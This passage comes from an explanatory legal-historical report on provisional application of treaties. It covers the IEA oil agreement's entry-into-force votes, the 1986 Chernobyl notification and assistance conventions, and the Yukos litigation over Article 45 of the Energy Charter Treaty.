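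Turkey could also leave more easily than the members that had ratified. A full member could not give its twelve months' notice until three years after provisional application began, so it could not leave before November 1978. A state applying the agreement provisionally could leave at any time on 60 days' notice by announcing that it would not consent to be bound, though no signatory did so.

### How the treaty reached its entry threshold

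The agreement was to enter into force ten days after six or more states had consented to be bound, provided that together they held 60 per cent of the votes. Each country had three general votes plus a share of another hundred, distributed according to oil consumption. The United States held 48 of that hundred and Japan 15, while Ireland and Luxembourg had none.

Eleven states had consented by 9 January 1976. The table gives the dates from the IEA's membership chart and the voting weights from Article 62 of the 1974 text.

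| State | Consent to be bound | Combined weight | Running total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Luxembourg | 24 April 1975 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 30 April 1975 | 18 | 21 |
| Denmark | 19 June 1975 | 4 | 25 |
| Ireland | 28 July 1975 | 3 | 28 |
| Germany | 20 October 1975 | 11 | 39 |
| United Kingdom | 30 October 1975 | 9 | 48 |
| Spain | 17 November 1975 | 5 | 53 |
| Switzerland | 8 December 1975 | 4 | 57 |
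| Canada | 17 December 1975 | 8 | 65 |
| Sweden | 18 December 1975 | 5 | 70 |
| United States | 9 January 1976 | 51 | 121 |

The treaty needed 60 per cent of the 148 votes, which meant 89. Enough states had consented by the end of October 1975, but even at Christmas the ten consenting states held only 70 votes, or 47 per cent. The United States consented after Congress passed energy legislation in December, raising the total to 121. The treaty entered into force ten days after the US consent, on 19 January 1976.

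Without the United States, the others would have needed 19 more votes. The Netherlands, Austria and Belgium would have brought the count to 84 by the end of July 1976, still short of the threshold. Italy's nine votes would have met it on 3 February 1978, bringing the count to 93. If every other government had kept to the same timetable, entry into force without the United States would have come more than two years later. New Zealand's joining raised the total number of votes to 151, but this does not change the result.

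The United States had no formal veto, because the other fifteen signatories together held 97 votes. Without the United States, however, the threshold could be met only if Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Italy all consented, since losing even Italy's or Britain's nine votes would have left 88.

An earlier American decision would not have shortened the overall wait much. If the United States, the agency's largest member, had consented in the summer of 1975, it would have been one of only five states to do so, and the treaty would still have had to wait for Germany. By the table's figures, Germany's consent on 20 October would have brought the total to six states with 90 votes, and the treaty would have entered into force on 30 October. The agency would still have spent nearly a year without a treaty in force. Provisional application was useful because most governments were slow to consent,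 including the United States, the most consequential of them.

### Japan's different route

The table gives a date for Japan's consent, but the legal position is less clear than the date suggests. According to the IEA, Japan did not ratify the agreement separately because it considered itself sufficiently bound by the OECD council's decision and by the governing board's decision adopting the programme.

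Article 13(b) of the council's decision let a country that had signed the agreement stay in the agency after the agreement had ceased to apply to it. The country had to notify both the governing board and Belgium in writing that the board's adoption of the programme was binding on it. Unless the board decided otherwise, the country could then remain with the same rights and obligations as a full party. Its membership therefore depended on the other members' continued acceptance in a way that a treaty party's did not.

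The published records disagree on Japan's status. The IEA's membership chart gives 30 April 1975 as the date of Japan's consent to be bound and 19 January 1976 as the date of entry into force. The IEA's total of 121 votes also includes Japan's 18. Verdragenbank's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, the Dutch government's online treaty record, gives the same two dates. But the United Nations Treaty Series, which published the treaty after Belgium registered it in May 1977, lists only ten states for 19 January 1976, and Japan is not among them. Italy and Turkey are also missing from the list, but they had not yet consented when Belgium registered the treaty.

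Japan may have sent its Article 13(b) notice on 30 April 1975, the day before the deadline. The IEA could then have counted it as consent, while Belgium could have left it out because it was not a notification under Article 67. This would explain both lists, though neither list confirms it. If so, the agreement never entered into force for Japan as a treaty, and Japan's identical obligations came from the board's decision alone.

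The threshold was met even without Japan, since ten other states held 103 of the 148 votes, or almost 70 per cent. But if Japan's notice did not count, the American position would have been stronger than the table implies. The fourteen signatories other than Japan and the United States held only 79 votes, too few to bring the treaty into force without the United States.

For Japan, the binding decisions permanently replaced ratification rather than just covering the wait for it. This required an existing organisation with the power to bind its members, a decision adopting the full text of the treaty, and a rule giving a country that took this route the same standing as a party. All sixteen signatories could have used this route, but only Japan did.

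### Provisional membership for latecomers

Countries that had not signed in November 1974 could join later by accession, which normally required them to finish their national procedures first. The original Article 71 let them accede provisionally, but only until 1 May 1975. New Zealand applied on 29 January 1975, the board invited it to join at a meeting on 5–7 February, and its provisional accession took effect on 21 March. It became a full party in January 1977.

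In May 1976 the board removed the cut-off date and gave itself the power to set, by majority, a time limit for each new member. Greece then acceded provisionally in September 1976 and became a full party ten months later. Portugal acceded provisionally in May 1980 and became a full party after fourteen months. Australia, Finland and France did not use the procedure and acceded only once they were ready to be fully bound.

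The agency was more cautious in these cases than the founders had been in 1974, when they began applying the agreement without examining one another's readiness. A new member had to be "able and willing" to meet the programme's requirements, and the agency examined its oil stocks, data and legal powers before the board invited it to join. This took many months for most countries and more than a year for Portugal. Provisional accession therefore shortened only the last stage, after the other members were satisfied that the newcomer could meet the requirements.

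### What the members had to do

Without provisional application, the agreement could hardly have worked as written. The agreement required one of the agency's standing groups to report on technical questions by 1 April 1975, a month before the deadline for signatories to give their consent. The board had to take several decisions on reserves by 1 July. It was already holding its ninth meeting on 27 May, when ministers attended for the first time.

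The IEA lists many other activities in 1975. It set up an information system on the oil market and a permanent framework for consulting oil companies. Executives from fifteen companies formed a board to advise on emergency sharing. Members committed to cutting their expected oil imports for the year by a total of two million barrels a day, and agreed to raise their reserves from 60 to 70 days of net imports by the start of 1976. They also paid their contributions to the agency's budget.

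Governments could do most of this work with the powers they already had. They could send officials to meetings, supply data and pay their share of a modest organisation's costs. The reserve requirement was more demanding, since it could involve ordering companies to hold oil. Reserves were evidently a sensitive subject from the beginning, as Austria and Turkey made declarations about their stocks when they signed. The board concluded that these declarations were consistent with the agreement.

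While the agreement was still provisional for every member, no government had to carry out the most demanding duties, which were to impose compulsory cuts in consumption and to direct its companies to supply another member. The IEA's chronology records no activation of the oil-sharing system in 1974 or 1975, and the agency did not test the system until 1976, the year the treaty entered into force.

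According to the IEA's own history, no member tried to excuse non-performance during its period of provisional application by pointing to missing legislation. The history draws on internal records, and although the agency has an interest in presenting its early years as a success, there is no particular reason to doubt the claim. But it deserves less weight because the duties most likely to exceed governments' legal powers were dormant, and a government needs an excuse only when it has failed to do something.

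New Zealand's experience suggests that members could go a long time without complete legislation and without needing to mention it. The country's statute on the agreement, the *International Energy Agreement Act 1976*, became law on 14 December 1976 (New Zealand Legislation, 1976). New Zealand deposited its definitive accession fifteen days later, after 21 months as a provisional member. Until the act passed, the government had no statute made for this purpose, though other laws may have given it some of the powers it needed.

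The agency faced a harder test in 1979, when the revolution in Iran removed Iranian oil from the market. By then only Turkey was still applying the agreement provisionally. IEA members agreed to reduce their demand by about 5 per cent, less than the 7 per cent shortfall that would have triggered the sharing system. The agency used its emergency data system to monitor supplies, but its chronology again records no activation of oil sharing.

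## The Chernobyl conventions: binding by signature, with provisional application as an option

The IEP Agreement required every signatory to start applying it at once. The two conventions concluded after the Chernobyl nuclear accident let each state choose whether to bind itself fully by signing, apply the treaty provisionally while it prepared to ratify, or sign and wait. The first convention entered into force 31 days after its adoption, but it then had only three parties, which did not include the Soviet Union.

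### From the accident to the text

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after instruments in Sweden had detected the fallout. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is separate from the oil agency founded in 1974, then brought governments together to draft two treaties. The Notification Convention would oblige states to warn others of an accident, and the Assistance Convention would organise help for a country that needed it.

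Sudan's delegate described the drafting in a speech in the IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1987). More than 500 government experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and drafted both conventions. Soviet specialists explained the accident at a separate review meeting in late August. On 23 September, the agency's board sent member states a draft final document with both conventions attached. The General Conference, in which all members sit, met in special session from 24 to 26 September and adopted the conventions on the last day, five months after the explosion.

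The Notification Convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, according to the status note in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The Assistance Convention followed on 26 February 1987. The first took one month from signature to entry into force and the second took five, compared with fourteen for the IEP Agreement.

The Philippine delegate complained that governments had not had time to study the two texts thoroughly, because the experts had drafted and finalised them in about a month. He called this unusual and apparently unprecedented in treaty-making. He still joined the consensus and said his delegation would sign, subject to ratification. But the Philippines did not sign the Notification Convention and acceded to it only in 1997.

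### What a signature could mean

Under Article 12 of the Notification Convention and Article 14 of the Assistance Convention, a state can consent to be bound by signature alone, by ratification after signature, or by accession. Each convention was to enter into force thirty days after three states had consented. Neither convention required the consent of any particular state or gave extra weight to states with many reactors.

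Article 13 of the Notification Convention and Article 15 of the Assistance Convention let states that needed more time declare that they would apply the convention provisionally until it entered into force for them. These declarations therefore rested on a clause that the negotiators had agreed in advance, unlike Syria's declaration of 2013.

Delegates who arrived in Vienna with full powers could sign as soon as the conference had adopted the texts. The IAEA explained the procedure in a notice of 22 September, *Action by States Following the Adoption of Conventions at the Special Session* (1986). A representative signing subject to ratification had to submit a formal note to that effect, unless the full powers already included the condition. Otherwise, the agency would assume that the state had chosen to be bound by signature.

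A delegation that kept silent therefore committed its country. This reversed the United Nations' practice as depositary. The IAEA's rule favoured speed, but a careless delegation might bind its government by accident.

Few delegations seem to have been careless about how they signed. India and Indonesia both said they were signing subject to ratification, and Sudan's delegate told the conference that he was counting on his country's Constituent Assembly to ratify. Panama's delegate said he had powers to sign both conventions "without reservation", which sounds like definitive signature. But Panama did not become a party to the Notification Convention until it ratified in 1999, so its powers or a separate note presumably mentioned ratification.

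### Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway

Fifty-one states signed the Notification Convention on 26 September 1986, and three of them bound themselves by doing so. Two were Denmark and Norway, but later records omit the third. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1997), which lists the position at the end of 1996, notes that the convention entered into force thirty days after the third state's consent, but it names only Denmark and Norway as having consented on the first day.

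The missing state is Czechoslovakia, which broke up at the end of 1992 and whose successors, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, were listed by the agency by 1996, with effect from 1 January 1993. The 1989 edition of the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* records Czechoslovakia's consent as "signature, 26 Sep 86" and says the convention took effect for it on 27 October. The 1992 edition, published a few months before the country dissolved, has the same entry.

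All three states appear to have bound themselves deliberately. Czechoslovakia and Denmark signed both conventions that day but accepted only the Notification Convention definitively. A delegation that had forgotten to mention ratification would probably have done so for both conventions. Norway bound itself to both, with a written statement excluding parts of the Assistance Convention.

Definitive signature remained rare. By July 1989 the Notification Convention had 72 signatories, but the only other state to have signed definitively was Malaysia, in September 1987.

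### Why the Assistance Convention took four months longer

Norway consented to be bound by the Assistance Convention when it signed in September 1986. The Soviet Union ratified on 23 December, and Byelorussia and Ukraine followed on 26 January 1987. Both were Soviet republics with their own seats in the United Nations and the IAEA, so each counted separately towards the threshold for entry into force. The convention took effect a month later, with these four as its first parties.

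Czechoslovakia and Denmark gave no reason for treating the two conventions differently, but the texts suggest one. A government can warn its neighbours of an accident without changing any law. Article 8 of the Assistance Convention, however, gives foreign helpers immunities and tax exemptions in the country that asked for help, and under Article 10 that country takes on most of the liability for damage they cause there. Parliaments and finance ministries usually have a say in such matters.

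Other states' actions fit this explanation. Finland approved the Notification Convention in December 1986 but the Assistance Convention only in November 1990, and it refused to apply the latter's liability clause where helpers had been grossly negligent. Sweden joined the first convention in February 1987 and the second in June 1992, and excluded its own citizens and residents from the immunities. Denmark was bound by the Notification Convention from the day it entered into force but had still not joined the Assistance Convention at the end of 1996. Even Norway, when it gave its definitive signature, excluded immunity from civil proceedings and exemption from taxes.

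### How much time the clauses saved

Judging by the status lists, the Notification Convention would have entered into force on about 26 February 1987, the same day as the Assistance Convention, if every state had needed to ratify. Finland deposited the first instrument on 11 December 1986 and the Soviet Union the second on 23 December. Byelorussia and Ukraine both deposited theirs on 26 January 1987, which would have reached the required three. By this estimate, definitive signature brought the convention into force four months earlier.

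Binding by signature probably saved four months at most. A government that can bind its country by signature can often ratify quickly too. South Africa, for example, signed and ratified both conventions on the same day in August 1987. If Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway had had to deposit instruments of ratification, they might have done so within days or weeks.

The low threshold arguably mattered more. If the convention had required ten consents, it would have entered into force in April 1987, following New Zealand's consent on 11 March. If it had required twenty, it would have entered into force in January 1988, following Jordan's. Requiring the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states would have delayed it until March 1990, because the United Kingdom was the last of them to ratify. These dates assume that governments would have kept to the same timetable under a different rule. Some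 might have moved faster if their consent had been holding up the treaty, though the United States does not seem to have hurried under the IEP Agreement's weighted threshold.

### A treaty in force among three states

When the Notification Convention entered into force, its three parties were Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway, and only Czechoslovakia had nuclear power stations. Its duty to warn the other two therefore covered very few of the world's operating power reactors, which Indonesia's delegate had put at 374.

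The Philippine delegate had warned the conference that a threshold of three would not necessarily help to achieve the convention's aims immediately. He suggested a number that better represented the international community, since the IAEA alone had 113 members.

Still, early entry into force had one lasting benefit, because each state that consented later became a full party about a month after depositing its own instrument, regardless of what other governments did. The Soviet Union, which ratified in December, was fully bound from 24 January 1987. Under a threshold of ten, it would have had to wait for five more states to consent and would have been bound only provisionally until April.

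The three parties opened the treaty to others but gave neighbouring countries little protection themselves. In the autumn of 1986, those countries got most of their protection from states applying the convention provisionally.

### The declarations of provisional application

In the IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), prepared for the special session, the conference appeals to signatories that are not yet bound by the conventions. It asks them to declare, "whenever possible", that they will apply one or both provisionally.

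Of the 58 states that had signed the Notification Convention by 2 October 1986, three bound themselves by signature, twelve declared that they would apply it provisionally, and 43 did neither. Algeria became the thirteenth state to declare provisional application when it signed a year later. All thirteen made the declaration for both conventions.

The table takes the terms of the declarations from the IAEA's 1989 list, which is the fullest because it still includes East Germany. The later ratification dates come from the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. "Disputes" means the state rejected compulsory arbitration and the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

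| State | Stated period of provisional application | Limits stated at signature | Ratified the Notification Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | From signature until entry into force for it | Disputes | 23 December 1986 |
| Byelorussia | From signature until ratification | Disputes | 26 January 1987 |
| Ukraine | From signature until ratification | Disputes | 26 January 1987 |
| East Germany | No start date given | Disputes | 29 April 1987 |
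| China | Until entry into force for it | Disputes; no liability clause in cases of gross negligence | 10 September 1987 |
| Bulgaria | From signature until entry into force for it | Disputes | 24 February 1988 |
| Poland | From the convention's entry into force until ratification | Disputes | 24 March 1988 |
| West Germany | From signature | In accordance with West German law | 14 September 1989 |
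| United Kingdom | From signature | As far as existing laws, regulations and administrative arrangements permit | 9 February 1990 |
| Greece | No start date given | Within existing legislation | 6 June 1991 |
| Netherlands | Thirty days after signature, if the convention applied to another state | No liability clause | 23 September 1991 |
| North Korea | No start date given | Disputes | Never |
| Algeria (1987) | No start date given | Disputes; immunities; national law governs claims | 15 January 2004 |

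The communist governments mostly accepted the duties in full and refused only to let a court or arbitrator judge their performance. West Germany, Britain and Greece limited provisional application to what their national law allowed, but their declarations did not reject compulsory dispute settlement. The British wording is close to the limitation clause in the IEP Agreement, but it limited only Britain's obligations because it was in Britain's own declaration and not in the treaty.

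Limits of this kind probably did little to weaken the Notification Convention, because existing law would have let a ministry pass on information about an accident unless a statute forbade it. They could weaken the Assistance Convention more, because a government usually needs legislation before it can exempt foreign helpers from tax or lawsuits. When the United Kingdom ratified in 1990, it specified that it would exempt helpers only from income tax on their pay from the assisting state, and only if the help was free.

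The Netherlands was more selective, excluding the second paragraph of Article 10, on liability, from its provisional application of the Assistance Convention. If the convention was not in force for another state after thirty days, Dutch provisional application would begin only once the convention applied to another state, fully or provisionally. For the Notification Convention, the Dutch record gives a start date of 27 October 1986, the day that convention entered into force. For the Assistance Convention, the condition should have caused no delay, since West Germany and Britain had been applying it provisionally since 26 September.

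China excluded the same clause only in cases of gross negligence. A government that was unsure of one provision could thus accept the rest at once. This was harder under the IEP Agreement, which required a signatory to apply the whole treaty as far as its legislation allowed.

Loose wording left gaps in some countries' provisional obligations. Byelorussia and Ukraine accepted the obligations provisionally "until their ratification", but ratification took effect only after a month. Read literally, this wording ended their provisional duties on 26 January 1987, and their full duties began on 26 February. Poland's declaration left a similar gap in the spring of 1988. The Soviet Union and Bulgaria avoided the problem by promising to apply the conventions until they came into force for each country. Probably nobody thought the gap allowed Ukraine to withhold news of an accident, but a few more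 words would have closed it.

It was also unclear which states could rely on these promises. From 26 September 1986 the Soviet Union had obligations towards West Germany and Britain, which were also applying the conventions provisionally. Sweden, whose instruments had detected Chernobyl, had signed subject to ratification and made no declaration, so it probably had no treaty right to a warning until it became a party on 30 March 1987. It might well have received a warning during those six months anyway, because the Soviet Union's duties to the other states included notifying the IAEA and any state that an accident might affect.

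### The United States and the slower ratifications

The United States signed both conventions on the first day and attached one of the longest declarations on the list. It rejected compulsory dispute settlement and said it might ask to be repaid for any help it gave. If another country opted out of the immunity or liability rules, the United States would apply them to that country only to the extent that country applied them itself. The declaration contains nothing on provisional application.

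The United States ratified on 19 September 1988, after the Senate approved the conventions, and became a party on 20 October. For the two years before that, its only duty under the Notification Convention was a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. France was in the same position until April 1989. Belgium, which also had nuclear power stations, made no declaration and did not ratify until January 1999.

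Provisional application therefore made the most difference to countries that were willing to start early but slow to ratify. It covered about four months for the Soviet Union, three years for West Germany, almost three and a half years for the United Kingdom, nearly five years for Greece, and three days short of five years for the Netherlands.

Six signatories of the Notification Convention have never ratified it: Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Holy See, North Korea, Sierra Leone and Sudan. Sudan's delegate told the conference in 1986 that he trusted his country's assembly to act, but the Dutch record, updated in January 2026, still lists nothing for Sudan after its signature. Other signatories ratified more than 30 years after signing, among them Syria in 2018, Côte d'Ivoire in 2020, and Niger and Zimbabwe in 2021.

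North Korea is the only one of the six that declared provisional application, citing "the urgency of the question of nuclear safety". Unless it has since notified the others that it does not intend to become a party, it is formally still applying both conventions provisionally after forty years. Neither convention sets a deadline for ratification, so North Korea does not have to decide whether to become a party. The IEP Agreement, by contrast, required late signatories to request an extension and give reasons.

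Most countries eventually joined. The Notification Convention had 39 parties in July 1989 and 76 at the end of 1996. It now has 136, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The Assistance Convention has 131, according to the agency's page *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

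### Duties narrow enough to accept quickly

The procedures would have achieved much less if the conventions had imposed heavier obligations. The Notification Convention covers only accidents that could send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. After such an accident, a government must report what happened and supply the information it has. The convention does not require it to shut a reactor, admit inspectors or pay for damage abroad.

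Assistance is almost entirely voluntary under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. States must tell the agency which experts, equipment and materials they could make available, but when a request arrives, each party decides whether it can help, how much and on what terms. A party has more definite duties if it asks for help itself, and the duties on immunity and liability made some parliaments hesitate.

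The conventions let a state declare that it does not accept compulsory dispute settlement, and the Assistance Convention also lets it opt out of the immunities in Article 8 and the liability rules in Article 10. China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States, four of the five nuclear-weapon states, opted out of compulsory dispute settlement when they signed. This removed a reason to delay, but a neighbour cannot take any of them to the International Court of Justice for concealing an accident without that state's consent.

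The negotiators also left out the most contentious subjects. Several delegations wanted the duty to notify to cover nuclear weapons and weapons tests, and others wanted rules on compensation or binding safety standards. Italy objected that a state did not have to report an accident whose effects stayed within its borders. West Germany thought affected neighbours should also have to exchange information about the effects. Sudan's delegate said the experts had done the least anyone could expect in the circumstances and hoped further steps would follow.

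The nuclear-weapon states dealt with military accidents by making separate promises. Article 3 lets a state report accidents that the convention does not cover, and all five announced they were ready to do so. Britain said it "would in practice" notify the IAEA and affected states of an accident at military facilities that might have cross-border effects. India, which had been reluctant, signed because of these assurances, saying it gave public declarations of policy the same weight as other international commitments. When it ratified in January 1988, it repeated this position but added that the convention had "serious and inherent defects", because it did not oblige the nuclear-weapon states to report accidents with their weapons.

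## When a state says its own law prevented provisional application

Britain, West Germany and Greece limited their provisional application of the nuclear conventions to what their national law allowed. Those conventions mainly concerned duties between governments, and nobody stood to gain much by testing what the limits meant. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which protects foreign investment in energy, contains a similar limitation clause, but the treaty also lets private investors take a government to arbitration. Whether Russia had to pay about $50 billion to the former majority shareholders of the oil company Yukos came to depend on that clause.

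The Hague District Court's *Judgment of 20 April 2016* (2016), one of several rulings in the dispute, reproduces Article 45(1) of the treaty. Under that article, each signatory applies the treaty provisionally "to the extent that such provisional application is not inconsistent" with that signatory's constitution, laws or regulations.

A state can opt out under Article 45(2) by making a declaration when it signs. It then only has to apply the part of the treaty on institutions, as far as its laws and regulations allow, but neither it nor its investors can claim the benefits of provisional application from other signatories. Russia did not make this declaration, but 12 of the 49 signatories did, according to a note that the Russian government sent to its parliament in 1996.

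The Yukos shareholders argued that a state that had not opted out could not later rely on the limitation clause. The arbitrators and the Hague judges rejected this argument, and Gazzini (2010), in *Provisional Application of the Energy Charter Treaty*, also concluded that the opt-out and the limitation clause work independently. A state could therefore sign without mentioning its national law and claim a conflict with that law years later.

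### Whole treaty or one provision at a time

The shareholders read Article 45(1) as all or nothing. On their reading, if the signatory's law permits provisional application of treaties in principle, the state must apply the entire treaty, including any provision that conflicts with its statutes. Otherwise, the state applies none of it.

Russia read the clause provision by provision. On this reading, a state applies each article before ratification unless doing so would conflict with its national law, in which case it can wait until it ratifies.

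Suppose that Varland, the imaginary country whose government has no power to requisition vaccine, has a constitution that permits provisional application and an epidemic treaty that uses the wording of Article 45(1). Under the all-or-nothing reading, Varland would have to release vaccine anyway, and would breach the treaty when it failed to deliver. Under Russia's reading, it could keep the vaccine until parliament changed the law.

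The most valuable provision of the Energy Charter Treaty for an investor is Article 26, in which each state consents to international arbitration. A state that can exclude this article may still owe the investor fair treatment, but the investor may have to seek it in that state's own courts.

### Kardassopoulos v. Georgia

Ioannis Kardassopoulos, a Greek investor, claimed an interest in a joint venture that had received a thirty-year concession over Georgia's oil pipelines in 1993. He accused Georgia of taking his rights through a series of official acts between November 1995 and May 1997. The treaty did not enter into force until 16 April 1998, so he could rely on it only if both Georgia and Greece had been applying it provisionally.

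In its July 2007 *Decision on Jurisdiction*, published by ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, the tribunal rejected Georgia's argument that provisional application was merely aspirational. It held that signatories had to apply the whole treaty as if it were already in force. The treaty covered only matters arising after its "entry into force", but the tribunal took these words to include the start of provisional application on 17 December 1994. Otherwise, an investor would have had no protection during the provisional period.

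Georgia also argued that Georgian and Greek law both ruled out provisional application. The tribunal required Georgia to prove this, and Georgia could not. A Georgian statute of October 1997 arguably excluded provisional application, but it came after the disputed acts and was not retroactive. The earlier Georgian laws and the Greek constitution did not address the subject, and the tribunal refused to treat the omission as a prohibition.

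The decision only weakly supports the all-or-nothing reading. Georgia had argued that its national law excluded provisional application altogether, so the tribunal did not have to decide what would happen if only one article of the treaty conflicted with national law.

### The Yukos decision of 2009

Yukos was once Russia's largest oil company. From December 2003, the Russian authorities sent it tax demands that eventually exceeded $24 billion. They auctioned its main production business for $9.37 billion to a new company, which the state-owned oil company Rosneft soon bought. Yukos went bankrupt in August 2006. By then its former chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a critic of President Vladimir Putin, was in prison.

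Three companies registered in Cyprus and the Isle of Man held about 61 per cent of Yukos. In February 2005 they began arbitrations against Russia, alleging that it had expropriated their investment. Russia had signed the Energy Charter Treaty in December 1994, but its parliament never ratified it.

The arbitrators accepted jurisdiction in three nearly identical decisions, including the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Interim Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2009). Their chairman, the Canadian lawyer Yves Fortier, had also presided over the Georgian case. The tribunal adopted the all-or-nothing reading, mainly because it took "such provisional application" to mean provisional application of "this Treaty", and therefore of the whole treaty.

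The tribunal also worried that if each article depended on national law, a government could wait for a dispute and then make "fluctuating, uncertain and un-notified assertions" about what its law had allowed. The tribunal accepted that negotiators could agree to such a system, but thought this would require much clearer wording.

State practice also supported this reading. Austria, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal, Romania and Turkey had each expressly relied on the limitation clause to avoid applying the treaty at all, rather than to exclude individual articles.

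### What Russian law allowed

Article 23 of Russia's 1995 law on international treaties permits provisional application if the treaty provides for it or the signatories agree to it. The president or the government, whichever decides to sign the treaty, also decides whether to apply it provisionally. Russia did not seriously dispute that its law allowed provisional application in principle, so it lost under the all-or-nothing reading.

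The same article requires the government to submit any treaty that needs parliament's approval to the lower house, the Duma, within six months of the start of provisional application. Only a federal law can extend the provisional period. The government submitted the Energy Charter Treaty in August 1996, twenty months after signing it. Russia argued that its provisional application had become unlawful when the six months ran out. The arbitrators called the limit "merely an internal requirement" that did not end provisional application automatically. That would be a complete answer under an ordinary treaty, but it is less convincing here because the Energy Charter Treaty itself requires provisional application only as far as national law allows.

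In case they were wrong about the all-or-nothing reading, the arbitrators also tested the arbitration clause separately against Russian law. Russia's foreign investment laws of 1991 and 1999 both mentioned arbitration. Russia argued that its law allowed arbitration of commercial disputes between equals, but that disputes about sovereign acts such as taxation belonged in its courts unless a treaty provided otherwise.

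Russian law and the Energy Charter Treaty seemed to refer to each other on whether arbitration was allowed. The 1991 law allowed another procedure if a treaty "in force" established one, and the 1999 law referred to Russia's international treaties. Whether Russian law permitted arbitration therefore depended partly on whether the Energy Charter Treaty counted, but whether the treaty's arbitration clause applied depended on whether Russian law permitted it.

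The Russian government had given parliament conflicting accounts. In a 1996 note, it told the Duma that the Energy Charter Treaty was consistent with Russian legislation, and the arbitrators relied on that statement. But when it submitted an investment treaty with Argentina in 1999, it said that the 1991 investment law had no mechanism for international arbitration of investment disputes. The Hague judges later gave more weight to statements like the one from 1999 and discounted the 1996 note as a general assurance from a government that wanted parliament to ratify.

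### The awards and the Dutch courts

In July 2014 the arbitrators ordered Russia to pay the three companies a total of $50.02 billion, plus interest and costs. They had reduced the damages by a quarter because Yukos had committed some tax fraud that contributed to its losses.

The arbitrations had their legal seat in The Hague, so Russia could ask the Dutch courts to set the awards aside. The Hague District Court set them aside in April 2016. It said that "to the extent" describes a degree, and that "if" would have suited the arbitrators' reading better. It also pointed to the reference to regulations. A minor regulation is unlikely to ban provisional application in general, but it could easily conflict with a particular article. Article 45(2) uses almost the same words for only the part of the treaty on institutions, where an all-or-nothing test makes little sense.

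The judges also rejected the objection that a state may not use national law to escape a treaty, because this treaty itself made national law a limit, as Guideline 12 of the ILC Guide allows. The court's reading seems to fit the treaty's wording better. The six states' conduct shows that a government could use the clause to avoid the whole treaty, but does not rule out using it to avoid only part.

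But the arbitrators had also tested each provision and found no conflict, so Russia's victory also depended on what "inconsistent" meant. The shareholders argued that there was a conflict only if Russian law prohibited this kind of arbitration. The Hague District Court held that it was enough for Russian law to provide no legal basis for it. Article 68 of the IEP Agreement had left a similar doubt about missing legislation. In this case, the answer determined whether the arbitrators had any power to make their awards.

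The shareholders appealed and won in February 2020. The Hague Court of Appeal found no incompatibility with Russian law, according to its summary of the judgment, *Russian Federation loses appeal concerning the Yukos arbitration* (2020). fDi Intelligence, a business publication, reports that the judges considered whether Russian law barred specific provisions and concluded that it did not. By that account, they accepted that a state might exclude part of the treaty, but only where its law actually barred that part. One of Russia's lawyers, Albert Jan van den Berg, complained that five legal forums had now accepted five competing interpretations of the clause. Russia kept the same justification, with a ministry insisting that the arbitration clause fell outside provisional application, according to Neftegaz.RU, a Russian energy news site.

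Russia then appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which quashed the Court of Appeal's judgment but upheld only one of Russia's grounds (*Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal's Judgement in arbitration case Yukos*, 2021). The High Court of Justice's *Hulley Enterprises Limited v The Russian Federation* (2026), an English judgment on enforcement, recounts the later history. The Supreme Court rejected Russia's challenge to the arbitrators' jurisdiction and sent back only its allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitrations. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dismissed that allegation in February 2024, mainly because Russia had raised it too late. On 17 October 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal, and AP (2025) quoted the court as saying this brought "a definitive end" to the challenge.

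### Collecting the money

The final ruling settled the validity of the awards, but the shareholders still had to find Russian property they could seize. With interest, the debt had passed $65 billion by October 2025, according to *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025) by OSW, a Warsaw research institute.

The English courts held that Russia could not reargue whether it had agreed to arbitrate, because the Dutch courts had already decided the point. On 2 March 2026 the High Court dismissed most of Russia's remaining objections. Russia blocked only the enforcement of about $50 million in arbitration costs, according to the law firm BCLP's summary, *Latest development in the USD 50 billion Yukos saga*. Russia appealed, and the Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million as security because of a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost, according to Law360's *Russia Must Put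 Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*. A federal court in Washington has considered pausing the American enforcement case while a higher court decides a similar one, according to Law360's *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case*.

Two of the companies are also asking Belgian courts to let them collect from Russian assets at Euroclear, the securities depository in Brussels, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026). They also tried to join the Russian central bank's lawsuit over the EU rules that restrict the return of frozen assets, but an EU court refused, according to Life.ru's *Суд ЕС не пустил экс-акционеров ЮКОСа в процесс по иску ЦБ* (2026).

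Another creditor's case in Finland suggests how hard collection can be. Yukos Capital, a Luxembourg company with its own 2021 award, is seeking €4.3 billion there. Коммерсантъ's *Yle сообщила о попытках взыскать с РФ и «Газпрома» в Финляндии* (2026) reports that the Finnish broadcaster Yle expects Yukos Capital and other creditors to recover only a small part of their claims because Finland has too few Russian assets to seize.

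### Leaving the treaty in 2009

Russia notified Portugal, the depositary, on 20 August 2009 that it did not intend to become a party. Under Article 45(3), its provisional application, which had lasted almost fifteen years, ended 60 days later, on 19 October. This did not affect the Yukos claims, which concerned acts Russia committed while it was still applying the treaty.

After a state leaves, the treaty also requires it to keep applying the rules on investment protection and dispute settlement for twenty years to investments that other signatories' investors made during its provisional application. The arbitrators put the end of that period for Russia at 19 October 2029, so Russia's obligations after leaving will have lasted longer than its provisional application did.

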